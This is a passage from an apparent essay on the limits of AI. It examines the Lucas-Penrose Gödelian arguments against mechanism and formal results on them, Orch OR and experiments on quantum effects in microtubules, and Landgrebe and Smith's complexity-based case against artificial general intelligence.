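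Lucas accepted that people sometimes contradict themselves, but he regarded these contradictions as mistakes rather than policies. When people notice a contradiction, they usually give up one side of it. An inconsistent machine, he argued, would keep both sides and would then affirm every other sentence too, since in ordinary logic everything follows from a contradiction. He concluded that people are not inconsistent machines, because they don't believe everything.

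This reply underestimates what machines can do. A contradiction can stay hidden for years without affecting anyone's other beliefs, as happened with the logician Gottlob Frege's system for the foundations of arithmetic. In paraconsistent logics, a contradiction does not imply everything. And a program can correct its mistakes. Putnam noted that mathematicians sometimes change their minds about what they have proved, and that Gödel's theorem does not apply to programs that can do the same.

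The trial-and-error procedure for the halting problem is a simple example. It answers "never halts" until the program stops, then changes its answer to "halts". The Gödel sentence of a formal system states that a certain program never halts. If the system is consistent, the sentence is true, so the procedure affirms it and never withdraws it. All the answers that the procedure never withdraws are true, and no formal system proves exactly these answers, so Gödel's theorem doesn't limit them. The procedure has no mathematical insight, and many of its answers at any given time are wrong, but it shows that a machine can easily affirm true Gödel sentences if it is allowed to make mistakes.

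In 1962 the philosopher C. H. Whiteley replied to Lucas with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". If Lucas asserts it, he contradicts himself, because he is asserting that he cannot consistently do so. The sentence is therefore true, and anyone else can say so without contradiction. Lucas thus seems to have the same kind of limitation as the machines in his argument, but nobody would conclude that other people's minds are more powerful than his.

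The comparison is inexact because Whiteley's sentence is about Lucas, whereas a Gödel sentence is about whole numbers and its truth doesn't depend on who asserts it. But Whiteley shows that being able to assert a sentence that another thinker cannot doesn't by itself prove greater mental power in general.

### Penrose's case against unknown programs

Penrose revived the debate in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and responded to critics in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). In the later book, he argues that mathematicians do not establish mathematical truths by using an algorithm they could know to be sound. Koellner agrees that this follows from Gödel's theorem, given reasonable assumptions about what mathematicians can know. If mathematicians knew that an algorithm was sound, they would also know that it was consistent, which the algorithm itself could not prove.

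To refute mechanism, Penrose must also rule out an algorithm that people could not know to be sound. One possibility is that people could know the algorithm without realising that it was equivalent to their own minds. Penrose finds this implausible because mathematicians build their proofs from simple and obvious steps. He argues that if they were shown the axioms and rules behind their thinking, they would recognise them as sound. The other possibility is that people could not know the algorithm at all. Penrose dismisses this partly because AI researchers work with programs that people can know.

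Putnam objected in a 1995 review that people might have the complete text of a program and still not understand it. This is often true of large programs and of the neural networks in current AI models. Engineers can print out every number in such a network without being able to tell from the numbers what it will do. Krajewski thinks Penrose's reasoning makes sense if one assumes that any system equivalent to human mathematics would look like textbook mathematics, with transparent axioms and rules. Mechanists don't have to accept this assumption, because they claim only that some program has the same output as the mind, and that program could lack transparent axioms and rules.

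### Penrose's second argument

*Shadows of the Mind* also contains an argument that doesn't require anyone to examine the program. The philosopher David Chalmers drew attention to it in 1995, and Penrose restated it the following year. It goes roughly as follows, where "I am F" means that the sentences I can prove are exactly the theorems of the formal system F:

1. Suppose that I am F.
2. I know that I am sound. So, on this supposition, F is sound.
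3. Let F′ be the system F with "I am F" as an extra axiom. On the same supposition, this axiom is true, so F′ is sound too.
4. So the Gödel sentence of F′ is true, and F′ does not prove it.
5. I have now proved that if I am F, the Gödel sentence of F′ is true. If I am F, then F proves this as well.
6. F′ contains everything in F, and also the axiom "I am F", so F′ proves its own Gödel sentence. This contradicts step 4.
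7. So I am not F. The argument works for any formal system, so mechanism is false.

This argument avoids Putnam's objection to Lucas. The soundness of F follows from the human's own soundness and the supposition "I am F", so the human does not need to examine F to see that it is consistent.

Chalmers found that the problem is the premise that I know I am sound, which leads to a contradiction even without assuming that I am a machine. Let N be the sentence "I cannot prove N". If I could prove N, then N would be true, because I am sound, and so I could not prove it. Therefore I cannot prove N. But that is N itself, so I have just proved N.

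The contradiction depends on two principles: whatever I can prove is true, and whatever I have derived from these principles is something I can prove. The logicians John Myhill and Richard Montague published versions of this result in 1960 and 1963. Stern, in *Penrose’s New Argument and Paradox*, reconstructs Penrose's argument and finds that it uses both principles. Because the two are inconsistent with each other, anything follows from them, including that mechanism is false. Chalmers concluded that "perhaps we are sound, but we cannot know unassailably that we are sound".

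Penrose replied that we can avoid the contradiction by considering only arithmetical sentences which state that some search never succeeds. N is not one of these. He also said that the argument requires me to suppose only that I am F, not that I know it.

The restriction to arithmetic blocks the contradiction Chalmers found, but it also blocks Penrose's argument. "I am F" is a statement about what a person can prove, not just about numbers. As Stern notes, if my knowledge that I am sound covers only arithmetic, I can no longer infer in step 3 that F′ is sound. I also can't count the conditional in step 5 as one of the sentences I can prove.

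Supposing "I am F" without knowing it doesn't help either. Krajewski points out that, to reach a contradiction this way, I would also have to know that F is sound. If I don't know that I am F, I cannot infer F's soundness from my own. I would have to see that F is sound by examining it, so Putnam's objection applies again.

Stern also considers versions of the argument that distinguish truth from provability and restrict the principles about each. In all of them, the principles Penrose needs are still inconsistent with each other.

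### Three versions of mechanism

Showing that one argument against mechanism fails doesn't rule out a better one. In *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, Koellner therefore describes a formal system called EAT, which contains arithmetic and axioms about truth and K, and asks what anyone could prove in it.

He makes the axioms about K as favourable to Lucas as he can. The idealised mathematician knows every truth of pure logic, even those with more symbols than there are particles in the observable universe. The mathematician draws every valid conclusion from what they know, never knows anything false, and always knows that they know what they know. They also know all these axioms. EAT avoids the paradox about N because its language has no sentence meaning "the mathematician cannot prove this sentence".

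Gödel's disjunction is a theorem of EAT, as the logician William Reinhardt proved. To find out whether mechanism itself can be refuted, Reinhardt distinguished three versions of it:

- Weak mechanism: some Turing machine has exactly the same mathematical output as the idealised mathematician.
- Strong mechanism: the mathematician knows that there is such a machine.
- Super-strong mechanism: there is a particular machine that the mathematician knows to have the same output.

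Reinhardt showed that EAT refutes super-strong mechanism. If the mathematician knew that a particular machine's output equalled K, they would know that this output was consistent, because K contains only truths. The machine would then have to prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out.

But Reinhardt also proved that weak mechanism is consistent with EAT. In 2000 Timothy Carlson proved Reinhardt's conjecture that strong mechanism is too. So these axioms allow the mathematician to know that they are a Turing machine, but not to know which one. Similarly, before a raffle is drawn, I can know that one of the tickets will win without knowing which.

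These theorems show that no one can refute mechanism from the axioms of EAT, though they do not show that mechanism is true. Since these axioms seem to include everything Lucas assumes about the mind, his supporters need another premise.

### Penrose's argument in DTK

EAT cannot express Penrose's second argument, which involves proving sentences about what one can prove. Gödel saw that such sentences lead to paradoxes. He told the logician Hao Wang that if someone could resolve these paradoxes, "one would get a clear proof that mind is not machine".

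Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, tests this hope with a system called DTK, which allows sentences about truth and provability to refer to themselves. DTK extends a theory of truth by Feferman that avoids paradox by applying the usual principles of truth only to sentences that are definitely true or false, which excludes "This sentence is not true."

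Koellner proves that Gödel's disjunction holds in DTK but that Penrose's argument is invalid there. He also proves that DTK can neither prove nor refute mechanism, and that the same is true of the existence of absolutely undecidable sentences. These results still hold under stronger principles about what the mathematician can prove. Koellner gives reasons to think that no plausible change to the theory of truth would alter them, but he has not proved this for every possible theory.

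Stern found theories of truth in which one can refute mechanism, but he rejects the refutation. In these theories, a sentence that is provable in ordinary logic may fail to be true. Let L be the sentence "L is not true". Every formal system that uses ordinary logic proves "L or not L", but these theories imply that "L or not L" is not true. If the mathematician proves only truths, their output therefore differs from that of every such system. This argument works only because these theories treat ordinary logic as unsound, and it uses nothing about human insight or Gödel's theorems. It is therefore a better reason to avoid these theories in this debate than to reject mechanism.

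### Is mechanism true?

Some writers hope to avoid these difficulties by not using Gödel's theorem. Savelyev (2018), in *Non-computability of human intelligence*, works directly with Turing machines and constructs a weak analogue of a Gödel sentence for a system that includes a human being. He concludes that some human thought processes, and therefore some physical processes, are not Turing computable. If he is right, both the chain's claim about physics and its claim about the brain are true. But his proof relies on a "weak soundness hypothesis", so, like Lucas's argument, it depends on a premise about human reliability that a mechanist can question.

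No one has proved or disproved mechanism. Lucas's and Penrose's arguments fail, but the idealised mathematician could still surpass every machine for some other reason. The question may not have a definite answer. Koellner doubts that the idea of an idealised human mind is clear enough for it to have one, and Stern doubts that anyone can give a coherent account of everything a human could prove.

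Gödel's theorem does rule out a proof, by the idealised mathematician, that a particular machine is sound and equivalent to themselves. The theorem would not stop engineers from building such a machine. Gödel told Wang that a theorem-proving machine equivalent to human mathematical intuition might exist, and that people might discover it empirically. They could test it on as many problems as they liked and find that it did at least as well as the best mathematicians on all of them, but they could not prove that this would always be so.

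## Is there evidence of uncomputable physics in the brain?

Step 3 of the chain from physics to AI requires that the brain use an uncomputable process, and Penrose's argument about mathematicians doesn't establish that it does. But the brain could still use one, and scientists can look for it. Penrose and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff have made the only developed proposal about where to look, called orchestrated objective reduction (Orch OR).

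### Orchestrated objective reduction

Quantum theory allows a particle to be in a superposition, a combination of states such as being here and being there. When physicists measure the particle's position, they find it in only one place. This change from a superposition to a single state is called collapse or reduction. The equation for an undisturbed quantum system doesn't include it, and physicists disagree about what causes it.

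Penrose thinks that gravity does. Mass curves space-time, so an object in two places at once should give space-time two shapes at once. Penrose argues that the passage of time is then not well defined for the superposition as a whole, which makes it unstable. He expects it to collapse by itself after a time of about

t = ħ / E,

where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and E is the gravitational self-energy of the difference between the two arrangements of mass. This is roughly the energy it would take to pull two copies of the object apart against their mutual gravity. A heavier object has a larger E and collapses sooner. The reduction is "objective" because it needs no observer.

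Hameroff suggested that this happens in microtubules, hollow cylinders about 24 nanometres across that help cells keep their shape. Their walls are made of 13 columns of a protein called tubulin. According to Orch OR, a tubulin can be in a superposition of two slightly different shapes, and many tubulins together perform a quantum computation until they reach Penrose's threshold. The superposition then collapses, which in this theory produces a moment of conscious experience and influences when neurons fire.

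Hameroff and Penrose first chose a collapse time of 25 milliseconds, to match a 40-per-second rhythm in the brain's electrical activity that they associate with consciousness. The energy required is

E = ħ / t = (1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ J s) / (0.025 s) ≈ 4.2 × 10⁻³³ J,

about a trillionth of the typical heat energy of one molecule at body temperature. To convert this into an amount of protein, one needs the energy per tubulin. Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński, in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, assume that the two shapes place each atomic nucleus about one nuclear diameter away from itself. They calculate that a billion tubulins would then collapse after 500 milliseconds, which works out at 2 × 10⁻⁴³ J each.

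A collapse after 25 milliseconds therefore takes 20 times as many tubulins, or 2 × 10¹⁰. Ma and Wang (2026) give the same figure in *Quantum theories of consciousness*. Together these tubulins weigh only about four billionths of a gram, but if a tenth of each neuron's tubulin takes part, as Hagan and colleagues assume, they are spread over about 20,000 neurons. They must all share one superposition, because a single tubulin would take about 16 years to collapse by itself.

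Since 2014 Hameroff and Penrose have also considered collapse times of about 10⁻⁷ seconds. The superposition would not have to last as long, but by Ma and Wang's figures it would need about 10¹⁵ tubulins. Conscious events also take much longer than 10⁻⁷ seconds, so Hameroff and Penrose suggest that fast oscillations in different microtubules combine into slower rhythms, as two slightly mistuned notes produce a slow beat.

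### Can a quantum state survive in a warm brain?

A superposition is very easy to disturb. If a passing molecule is deflected differently by the two arrangements of mass, it carries away information about them, and the superposition stops having any detectable effect, which physicists call decoherence. The brain is warm and wet, whereas builders of quantum computers often use extreme cold to prevent decoherence.

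In *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes* (1999), Tegmark estimated how long quantum superpositions could last in the brain. When a neuron fires, about a million sodium ions cross its membrane, so a neuron that was both firing and not firing would have a million ions on both sides at once. Collisions and electrical forces would destroy this superposition within 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁹ seconds. For microtubules, Tegmark considered a kink in the pattern of electric charge that travels along the microtubule. He estimated that if the kink were in a superposition of two places more than a microtubule's width apart, a single nearby ion would destroy the superposition in 10⁻¹³ seconds. Speech and thought take far longer, between a hundredth of a second and a second, so he concluded that the brain processes involved in cognition are classical.

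Hagan and colleagues replied that Orch OR involves no such kink. They replaced Tegmark's separation with one the size of a nucleus, treated tubulin as a molecule with positive and negative ends instead of a net charge, and accounted for water weakening electrical forces. They estimated that the superposition would last 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds, at least 250 times too short for a collapse at 25 milliseconds. To close this gap, they proposed that a gel of the protein actin surrounds bundles of microtubules and keeps disturbances hundreds of nanometres away. The superposition could then last 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ seconds, a range that includes 25 milliseconds. Afterwards the gel would liquefy, allowing the microtubules to exchange signals with the rest of the cell.

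Another of their objections is that Tegmark's formula predicts shorter survival at lower temperatures, whereas physicists observe the opposite. But the formula's behaviour near absolute zero doesn't show that it fails at 37 °C. Tegmark also deliberately gave the nearby ion the smallest uncertainty in position that quantum theory allows at body temperature, which makes his estimate of the survival time longer. Other estimates differ widely too. *Quantum Models of Mind* lists 10⁻⁹ seconds for a microtubule interacting with ions and 10⁻¹⁶ seconds for one interacting with dipoles.

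Hagan and colleagues are right that Tegmark analysed a different model, but their own calculation uses the electrical properties of only one tubulin, while Orch OR needs 2 × 10¹⁰ of them in a shared superposition. Disturbing any one of them can reveal which arrangement they are all in, which is why Tegmark divides his survival time for a neuron by the number of ions. If the surroundings disturb each tubulin independently, 10⁻⁴ seconds for one tubulin becomes 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ seconds for the whole group, and even the 10⁻¹ seconds estimated with the gel becomes 5 × 10⁻¹² seconds. Hagan and colleagues suggest that microtubules might correct errors as quantum computers do, but they infer this from the geometry of the protein lattice and have not observed it.

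### The search for gravitational collapse

Physicists can also test collapse outside the brain. The physicist Lajos Diósi independently proposed the same collapse time as Penrose and added equations for how the collapse happens. In these equations, particles receive tiny random kicks, and charged particles emit radiation when kicked.

*Underground test of gravity-related wave function collapse* (Donadi, Piscicchia and colleagues, 2021) describes a search for this radiation with a germanium detector beneath the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy, where rock blocks almost all cosmic rays. *Did the Gran Sasso Experiment Rule Out the Diósi-Penrose Theory?* (Curceanu, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2026) reports that the detector recorded 576 events in the energy range analyzed over about 62 days. The team expected 506 from known radioactivity and did not consider the excess good evidence of collapse.

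The predicted number of events depends on how widely the mass of each particle is spread out. A narrower spread means faster collapse and stronger radiation. If the spread is, following Penrose, the distance over which a nucleus in the crystal naturally varies in position, about 5 × 10⁻¹² metres, then by the team's formula the detector should have recorded about 140,000 extra events. The experiment therefore ruled out the combination of Diósi's equations with Penrose's choice of spread. To fit the result, the spread in Diósi's model has to be more than ten times as large.

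*Challenging Spontaneous Quantum Collapse with XENONnT* (2025) reports a stricter limit from a dark-matter detector filled with liquid xenon. Curceanu and colleagues give it as 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres, which is wider than a carbon atom. Such a limit would be a serious problem for Orch OR if Diósi's equations were correct. When mass is spread over more than an atom's width, moving a nucleus by its own diameter hardly changes the distribution of mass. Each tubulin would contribute far less energy, and a collapse after 25 milliseconds would require far more than 2 × 10¹⁰ tubulins.

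Penrose can reject Diósi's equations, though. Curceanu and colleagues, who include Diósi, stress that these experiments do not test the formula t = ħ / E. Penrose has not provided equations for the collapse, so his proposal doesn't predict any radiation. To test the formula directly, physicists would have to put something like a tiny mirror into a superposition and measure how long it lasted. Penrose and three colleagues proposed such an experiment, but nobody can yet isolate the mirror well enough.

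### Experiments on microtubules

Hameroff's interest in microtubules comes partly from anaesthesia. Anaesthetic gases bind to tubulin, and supporters of Orch OR think the gases cause unconsciousness by suppressing quantum effects in it. *The quantum-classical complexity of consciousness and orchestrated objective reduction* adds that decades of research on other proteins have produced no unified explanation of how anaesthetics work. Supporters predict that a microtubule-stabilising drug should make an animal harder to anaesthetise.

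In *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats*, Khan, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested this on eight male rats. They put each rat in a chamber with 4% isoflurane, an anaesthetic gas, and measured how long it took to lose the ability to turn over when placed on its back. They repeated this several times before and after injecting epothilone B. The people timing the rats did not know which ones had received the drug. After the injection, the rats took an average of 69 seconds longer to lose this ability (95% confidence interval 37 to 109 seconds), and the time increased in seven of the eight.

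The untreated sessions always came first, so the rats might have developed a tolerance to the gas. In four other rats not given the drug, the time also rose by 69 seconds, though over a longer period of about 70 days. Khan and colleagues' most cautious estimate is that tolerance added 40 seconds in the main experiment, which they consider too little to explain the result. But when they left out eight outlying measurements, the confidence interval for the increase fell to between 13 and 43 seconds, so tolerance could account for most or all of it. A group of rats given placebo injections on the same schedule would have helped settle this.

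A larger experiment on mice had mixed results. In *Microtubule-modulating drugs alter sensitivity to isoflurane in mice* (2025), 12 mice received epothilone D, a closely related drug, every day for two weeks, while 12 others received salt water. Epothilone D made the mice easier to anaesthetise. Half of them lost the reflex at an isoflurane concentration of 0.75%, compared with 0.97% for the untreated mice. Paclitaxel, another stabilising drug, had a small effect in the predicted direction, raising the concentration from 0.98% to 1.05%. Neither drug significantly changed how quickly the mice became anaesthetised.

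Michael Wiest, whose laboratory did the rat experiment, writes in *Conscious active inference II* that the mouse experiment "dramatically confirmed" an interaction between such drugs and isoflurane. Ma and Wang describe it as a broad replication. It supports the claim that drugs acting on microtubules can alter anaesthesia, but its result for epothilone D is the opposite of what Orch OR's supporters predict. Its doses and schedules differed from those in the rat experiment, so it isn't a failed exact replication. Even if microtubules affect anaesthesia, the effect need not be quantum. Neurons use microtubules to transport materials, and Khan and colleagues accept that disrupting this transport might reduce neural activity through a classical mechanism.

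Experiments with light provide more direct evidence of quantum effects in tubulin. Ma and Wang report that in 2024 Babcock and colleagues found signs of superradiance in microtubules. Superradiance occurs when many molecules emit light together and faster than they would separately. The molecules here were tryptophans, building blocks of tubulin that absorb ultraviolet light. In earlier work by Kalra and colleagues, energy from absorbed light travelled about 6.6 nanometres through microtubules. According to *Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning*, this distance fell to 5.6 nanometres with the anaesthetic etomidate and 5.8 nanometres with the anaesthetic isoflurane.

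These experiments used microtubules outside living brains, and the excited states lasted about 10⁻⁸ seconds, less than a millionth of 25 milliseconds. The experiments also involved energy moving between electrons after the absorption of light, whereas Orch OR requires a superposition of positions of atomic nuclei across thousands of cells.

Evidence for other quantum theories of the brain is no stronger. In 2022 Christian Kerskens and David López-Pérez reported brain-scan signals that occurred in time with the heartbeat, and attributed them to quantum entanglement. A critic replied that the brain pulses with each heartbeat, which could produce similar signals, and Ma and Wang found no independent replication by April 2026. The physicist Matthew Fisher has proposed that the brain uses the spins of phosphorus nuclei in clusters with calcium. On this theory, calcium with a nuclear spin might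 affect consciousness differently from calcium without one, but researchers who injected both kinds into anaesthetised mice found no significant difference.

### Penrose's extra assumption

Even if all these experiments had succeeded, they would have shown only that the brain uses quantum effects, not that it does anything uncomputable. Quantum computers can compute only the functions that ordinary computers can. Ma and Wang note that researchers have also reported quantum effects in photosynthesis, which is not evidence that plants do anything uncomputable.

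Standard models of quantum collapse, including Diósi's, do not make physics uncomputable either. In these models, the outcome is random, but a program can calculate the odds, and randomness of this kind adds no computing power.

Penrose must therefore also assume that the outcome of a collapse in the brain is not purely random but depends on something no program could reproduce. He concludes from Gödel's theorem that human understanding is uncomputable. Known physics seems to offer only computable laws and chance, but physicists have no agreed theory of collapse, so he expects to find the uncomputable process there. The only support for this assumption is the argument about mathematicians, which fails; neither the formula t = ħ / E nor the experiments support it. Penrose also hasn't stated a rule for the outcomes, so nobody can yet say which uncomputable function the brain is supposed to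 evaluate.

Not everyone interested in Orch OR needs this assumption. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) also considers a weaker requirement, that consciousness involves some kind of quantum computation. Quantum computation alone would give no reason to think that human abilities are beyond computers.

Penrose's supporters could also test a consequence of the assumption. If the outcomes always have exactly the odds that quantum theory predicts, whatever the person is thinking about, the uncomputable rule would give people no advantage over a program with a random source. For the rule to help a mathematician, the outcomes must depart from those odds in a useful way. For example, quantum theory might give a certain collapse an even chance of going either way, while in fact it usually goes one way when the mathematician is considering a true Gödel sentence and the other way when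 the sentence is false. If the mathematician considered 1,000 true sentences and 900 of the collapses went the same way, that would be overwhelming evidence that quantum theory's odds were wrong.

Nobody has observed uncomputable physics in the brain. *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026) lists several proposed tests of a link between consciousness and quantum theory, including checking quantum computers for unexpected outputs, experimenting on living organisms, and measuring widely separated entangled particles with a human observer watching each one. A surprising result would be a major discovery about quantum theory, but the outcome probabilities it revealed might still be computable.

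### Could an experiment show that a process is uncomputable?

No finite list of results could prove that a process in the brain is uncomputable, just as none could prove that a device solves the halting problem. A more useful question is whether an experiment could make uncomputability the best explanation of its results.

Suppose experimenters write 200 programs, half of which halt after an extremely long run and half of which never do, and make it hard to tell which are which. A mathematician then classifies all 200 correctly. The chance of doing this by guessing is 1 in 2²⁰⁰, so luck is not a plausible explanation. But the experimenters knew the answers from the method they used to construct the programs, and the mathematician might have discovered that method.

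The same difficulty arises with harder questions. People can confirm an answer by running a program until it halts or by finding a proof in some formal system. A computer could have reached the same answer by running the same program or listing the proofs of that system. A person who gave correct answers decades before anyone else could check them would show astonishing insight, but a computer could also have found every answer that others confirmed in this way. The remaining answers might be the uncomputable ones, but nobody could check them.

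The evidence would therefore have to be indirect and, as Deutsch argued, depend on a successful theory, in this case a theory of collapse. Physicists could start by measuring whether heavier objects collapse sooner in the laboratory, as Penrose's formula predicts. They would then need equations for the outcomes of collapse that made other correct predictions and implied that no program could reproduce those outcomes. Neuroscientists would have to find superpositions in living neurons that lasted until the predicted collapse. They would also have to show that preventing the collapse, without otherwise harming the cells, damaged people's ability to understand mathematics. None of this has happened.

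Evidence against Orch OR would be easier to obtain. If physicists kept a sufficiently heavy object in a superposition for much longer than ħ / E, they would show that Penrose's formula is wrong, and Orch OR would lose its mechanism. If the object collapsed after about ħ / E, they would still have to find out whether anything other than chance determined the outcome.

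## Could anyone obtain a working model of the brain?

Even if every process in the brain is computable, people might never find out how to compute what it does. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Jobst Landgrebe, a scientist who founded a German AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith base their case against human-level AI on this possibility. They accept that the brain obeys the laws of physics but deny that anyone could ever have a mathematical model of it good enough to build a machine with human intelligence.

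They call such a machine an artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI that is at least as intelligent as people, or that copes about as well as people do with the world they live in. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. The only way to build an AGI is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
2. To emulate a system, engineers need a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
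3. Nobody can construct such a model for a complex system.
4. The human brain and nervous system form a complex system.
5. So an AGI is impossible.

Landgrebe and Smith (2025) keep the core argument from the 2022 first edition of their book. They think no machine will match the general intelligence of even a crow. They consider this mathematically impossible, like writing a program that solves the halting problem, and not just beyond present technology.

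Landgrebe and Smith call a system complex when its parts depend on each other, energy flows through it so that it never settles into equilibrium, it behaves differently in different contexts, and the range of states open to it changes over time. Turbulent water is one of their simpler examples, and a conversation is a harder one because each remark changes the context for the next. Landgrebe and Smith accept that scientists can model parts of such systems for limited purposes. They rule out only a "synoptic and adequate" model, one that covers the whole system well enough for engineers to reproduce its intelligence.

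### Ergodicity

The mathematical core of the argument is that complex systems are non-ergodic. A process is ergodic if its average along one history, over a long enough time, equals its average over all possible histories. In symbols,

(1/T) ∫₀ᵀ X(t) dt → E[X] as T → ∞,

where X(t) is the quantity at time t and E[X] is its average over all possible histories. Rolling a die is ergodic. One person who rolls it a million times gets an average of about 3.5, and so do a million people who roll it once each.

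In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith illustrate non-ergodicity with a gamble described by Ole Peters. In each round, a fair coin flip multiplies the player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6. The average of the two factors is 1.05, so the gamble seems to offer growth of 5% a round. But a win and a loss together multiply the player's wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. The typical factor per round is the square root of 0.9, or about 0.95, a loss of about 5%.

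Suppose many people start with £100 each and play 100 rounds. Their average wealth should be about £13,000, since 1.05¹⁰⁰ is about 131. But a player who wins exactly half the rounds ends up with 52p, and only about 14% of players finish with more than they started with. The average is high because a few players win enormous amounts, so it is usually a very poor prediction of what will happen to any one player.

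Landgrebe and Smith think machine learning involves a similar mistake. A learning system adjusts to reduce its average error on training examples. Statisticians can guarantee that it will probably do well on new examples, but only if these come from the same probability distribution as the training examples. If a car's software learns only from dry roads, the guarantee doesn't cover snow. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human intelligence and its surroundings are non-ergodic, so the examples a machine learns from will always differ from the situations it later meets.

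The gamble doesn't support this conclusion very well. It is non-ergodic, but its rule fits in one sentence, and a program can calculate the exact odds of every outcome. Someone who didn't know the rule could also learn it by watching one player for long enough, because the wins and losses are ergodic even though the player's wealth is not. *Why machines will still not rule the world* warns that the example does not generalise to real complex systems. This is fair, but then something other than non-ergodicity must make those systems impossible to model.

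A simpler case shows the same thing. Suppose a bag contains two coins, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 10% of the time. Someone draws a coin at random and tosses it forever. Each history averages either 90% or 10% heads, while the average over all possible histories is 50%, so the process is non-ergodic. But after 20 tosses, an observer can be almost certain which coin was drawn and can predict well from then on.

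Changing circumstances are a more serious problem for machine learning than non-ergodicity itself. But a system with no guarantee of success may still succeed. A person who learned to drive in Spain has no guarantee of coping with Norwegian ice either, but usually manages by slowing down and paying attention. Landgrebe and Smith say that the brain can respond adequately to such situations "without any preparation". They overlook the driver's years of experience and the hundreds of millions of years in which evolution shaped nervous systems. They would need to show that no machine could prepare in a comparable way, and the mathematics of ergodicity doesn't show this.

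### Could a computer simulate the brain's physics?

Opponents of Landgrebe and Smith often appeal to Deutsch's principle that a universal quantum computer could simulate any finite physical system. They argue that the brain is such a system, so a computer could in principle do whatever the brain does. *Why machines will still not rule the world* contains three objections to this reasoning.

One objection is that Deutsch's principle is a conjecture and not a theorem. That is true, though the known laws of physics support the principle. Landgrebe and Smith add that modern physics offers only incomplete models of nature, which apply mostly to artificial or idealised settings.

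They also point out that a simulation needs a starting state and a Hamiltonian, the expression for a system's energy that determines how its quantum state changes. For a brain, these would have to cover roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, along with the surroundings that constantly exchange energy and information with them. Nobody can write down such a model or measure such a state. This is a good objection to building an AI by copying a brain particle by particle.

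Landgrebe and Smith claim only that nobody can obtain a complex system's equations, parameters and starting conditions, not that its dynamics would be uncomputable if these were known. This undermines their comparison with the halting problem. No program solves the halting problem, so nobody could find one, even by luck or trial and error. If the brain's dynamics are computable, a program that reproduces them exists, and the question is whether anyone could find it or another program with the same abilities.

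Their remaining objection is that even an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only one history of a non-ergodic system and would not predict an open environment. This seems wrong as an objection to AI. If engineers connected an exact simulation of a good doctor's brain to cameras, microphones and a suitable body, it should be able to do what the doctor does, even though, like the doctor, it could not forecast everything that happened in the hospital.

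Landgrebe and Smith give a similar reply to people who cite the universal approximation theorem. According to this theorem, a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes, provided the inputs stay within a bounded range. They are right that the theorem doesn't show that training on finite data will find the required network. They also object that it assumes a fixed function from inputs to outputs, whereas people and their circumstances change. But the input can include everything that has happened to a person up to that point. The imaginary table that lists the odds of a person's next action after every possible sequence of inputs stays fixed even as the person learns and changes their mind.

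### Does AI need a model of the brain?

William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at the same university as Smith, reviews the book's first edition in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023). He distinguishes the book's claim that nobody currently knows a mathematical method for fully modelling complex systems from its stronger claim that no such method can exist. He thinks the book gives evidence only for the weaker claim. The book contains no proof about brains comparable to the proof that no program solves the halting problem.

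Landgrebe and Smith's argument is partly an appeal to authority. They write that a suitable method would require discoveries even more far-reaching than calculus, and that the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg concluded that no such advance would ever be possible. Rapaport answers that our hunter-gatherer ancestors could not have imagined calculus either. He also notes that the textbook Landgrebe and Smith use for their account of complex systems calls such systems "algorithmic" and rejects the idea that nobody can understand them.

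Rapaport also doubts that an AGI would need a perfect model. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to have the kind of reliability that a mathematical proof provides, whereas he would be satisfied if the cars had fewer serious accidents than human drivers. They also argue that a conversation program with an inadequate model of language might answer an urgent cry for help with a routine question, or fail to understand a pun. People also make both mistakes. Rapaport adds that any useful model, including the models of the world that people carry in their heads, leaves things out, because anyone who tried to take account of everything could never act.

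At one point the book does give a reason why approximations should fail: their results "deviate exponentially from reality", as happens in a chaotic system. But the simulated rat cortex of Nolte and colleagues showed that a chaotic system can still respond reliably, so an approximate model of a brain might fail to track any one person and still do what people can do.

The most doubtful step in the argument is the claim that an AGI can only be built by emulating the brain. Rapaport compares the argument to saying that only a ladder could take people to the moon, and that no ladder is long enough. Landgrebe and Smith defend the claim by citing the effects of neurological disease and drugs as evidence that intelligent behaviour requires the whole system to function. These effects show that human intelligence depends on many parts of the brain working together, but not that every intelligent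 thing needs the same parts.

Evolution gives a further reason to doubt this step. Animals varied, and those that coped better with their surroundings left more descendants. This process produced human brains, however complex they are, without a model of them, so creating human intelligence can't require a mathematical model of it. This doesn't prove that people could repeat the process in software, since evolution took an enormous amount of time and involved the whole living world.

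Engineers already use a less extreme version of this approach. A training program repeatedly makes small changes to the numbers in a neural network to reduce the network's errors, so the engineers need neither equations that describe how people talk nor a theory of the people who wrote the training text. Landgrebe and Smith would answer that the finished network is itself an implicit mathematical model, and that it captures only some of the regularities in its training data. They regard large language models, which learn to predict text, as partial models that get syntax mostly right. That may be a fair description of a particular network, but a claim about how far such networks can improve is a prediction about engineering, and testing it would require seeing what the networks can do.

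### Uses that nobody could list in advance

A related argument starts from how living things improvise. *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman, 2022) describes someone who stops a ceiling leak with a cork wrapped in a wax-soaked rag and held in place with duct tape. The person has noticed what psychologists call affordances, which are opportunities or obstacles that the surroundings present to someone with a goal.

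Roli and colleagues claim that nobody could list all the affordances of an object in advance. An engine block, for example, can drive a car, serve as the chassis of a tractor, hold down papers, store wine bottles in its cylinders or crack coconuts on its corners. People also can't deduce one use from another. Someone could know that the block is heavy enough to hold down papers without knowing that its corners are sharp enough to crack a coconut.

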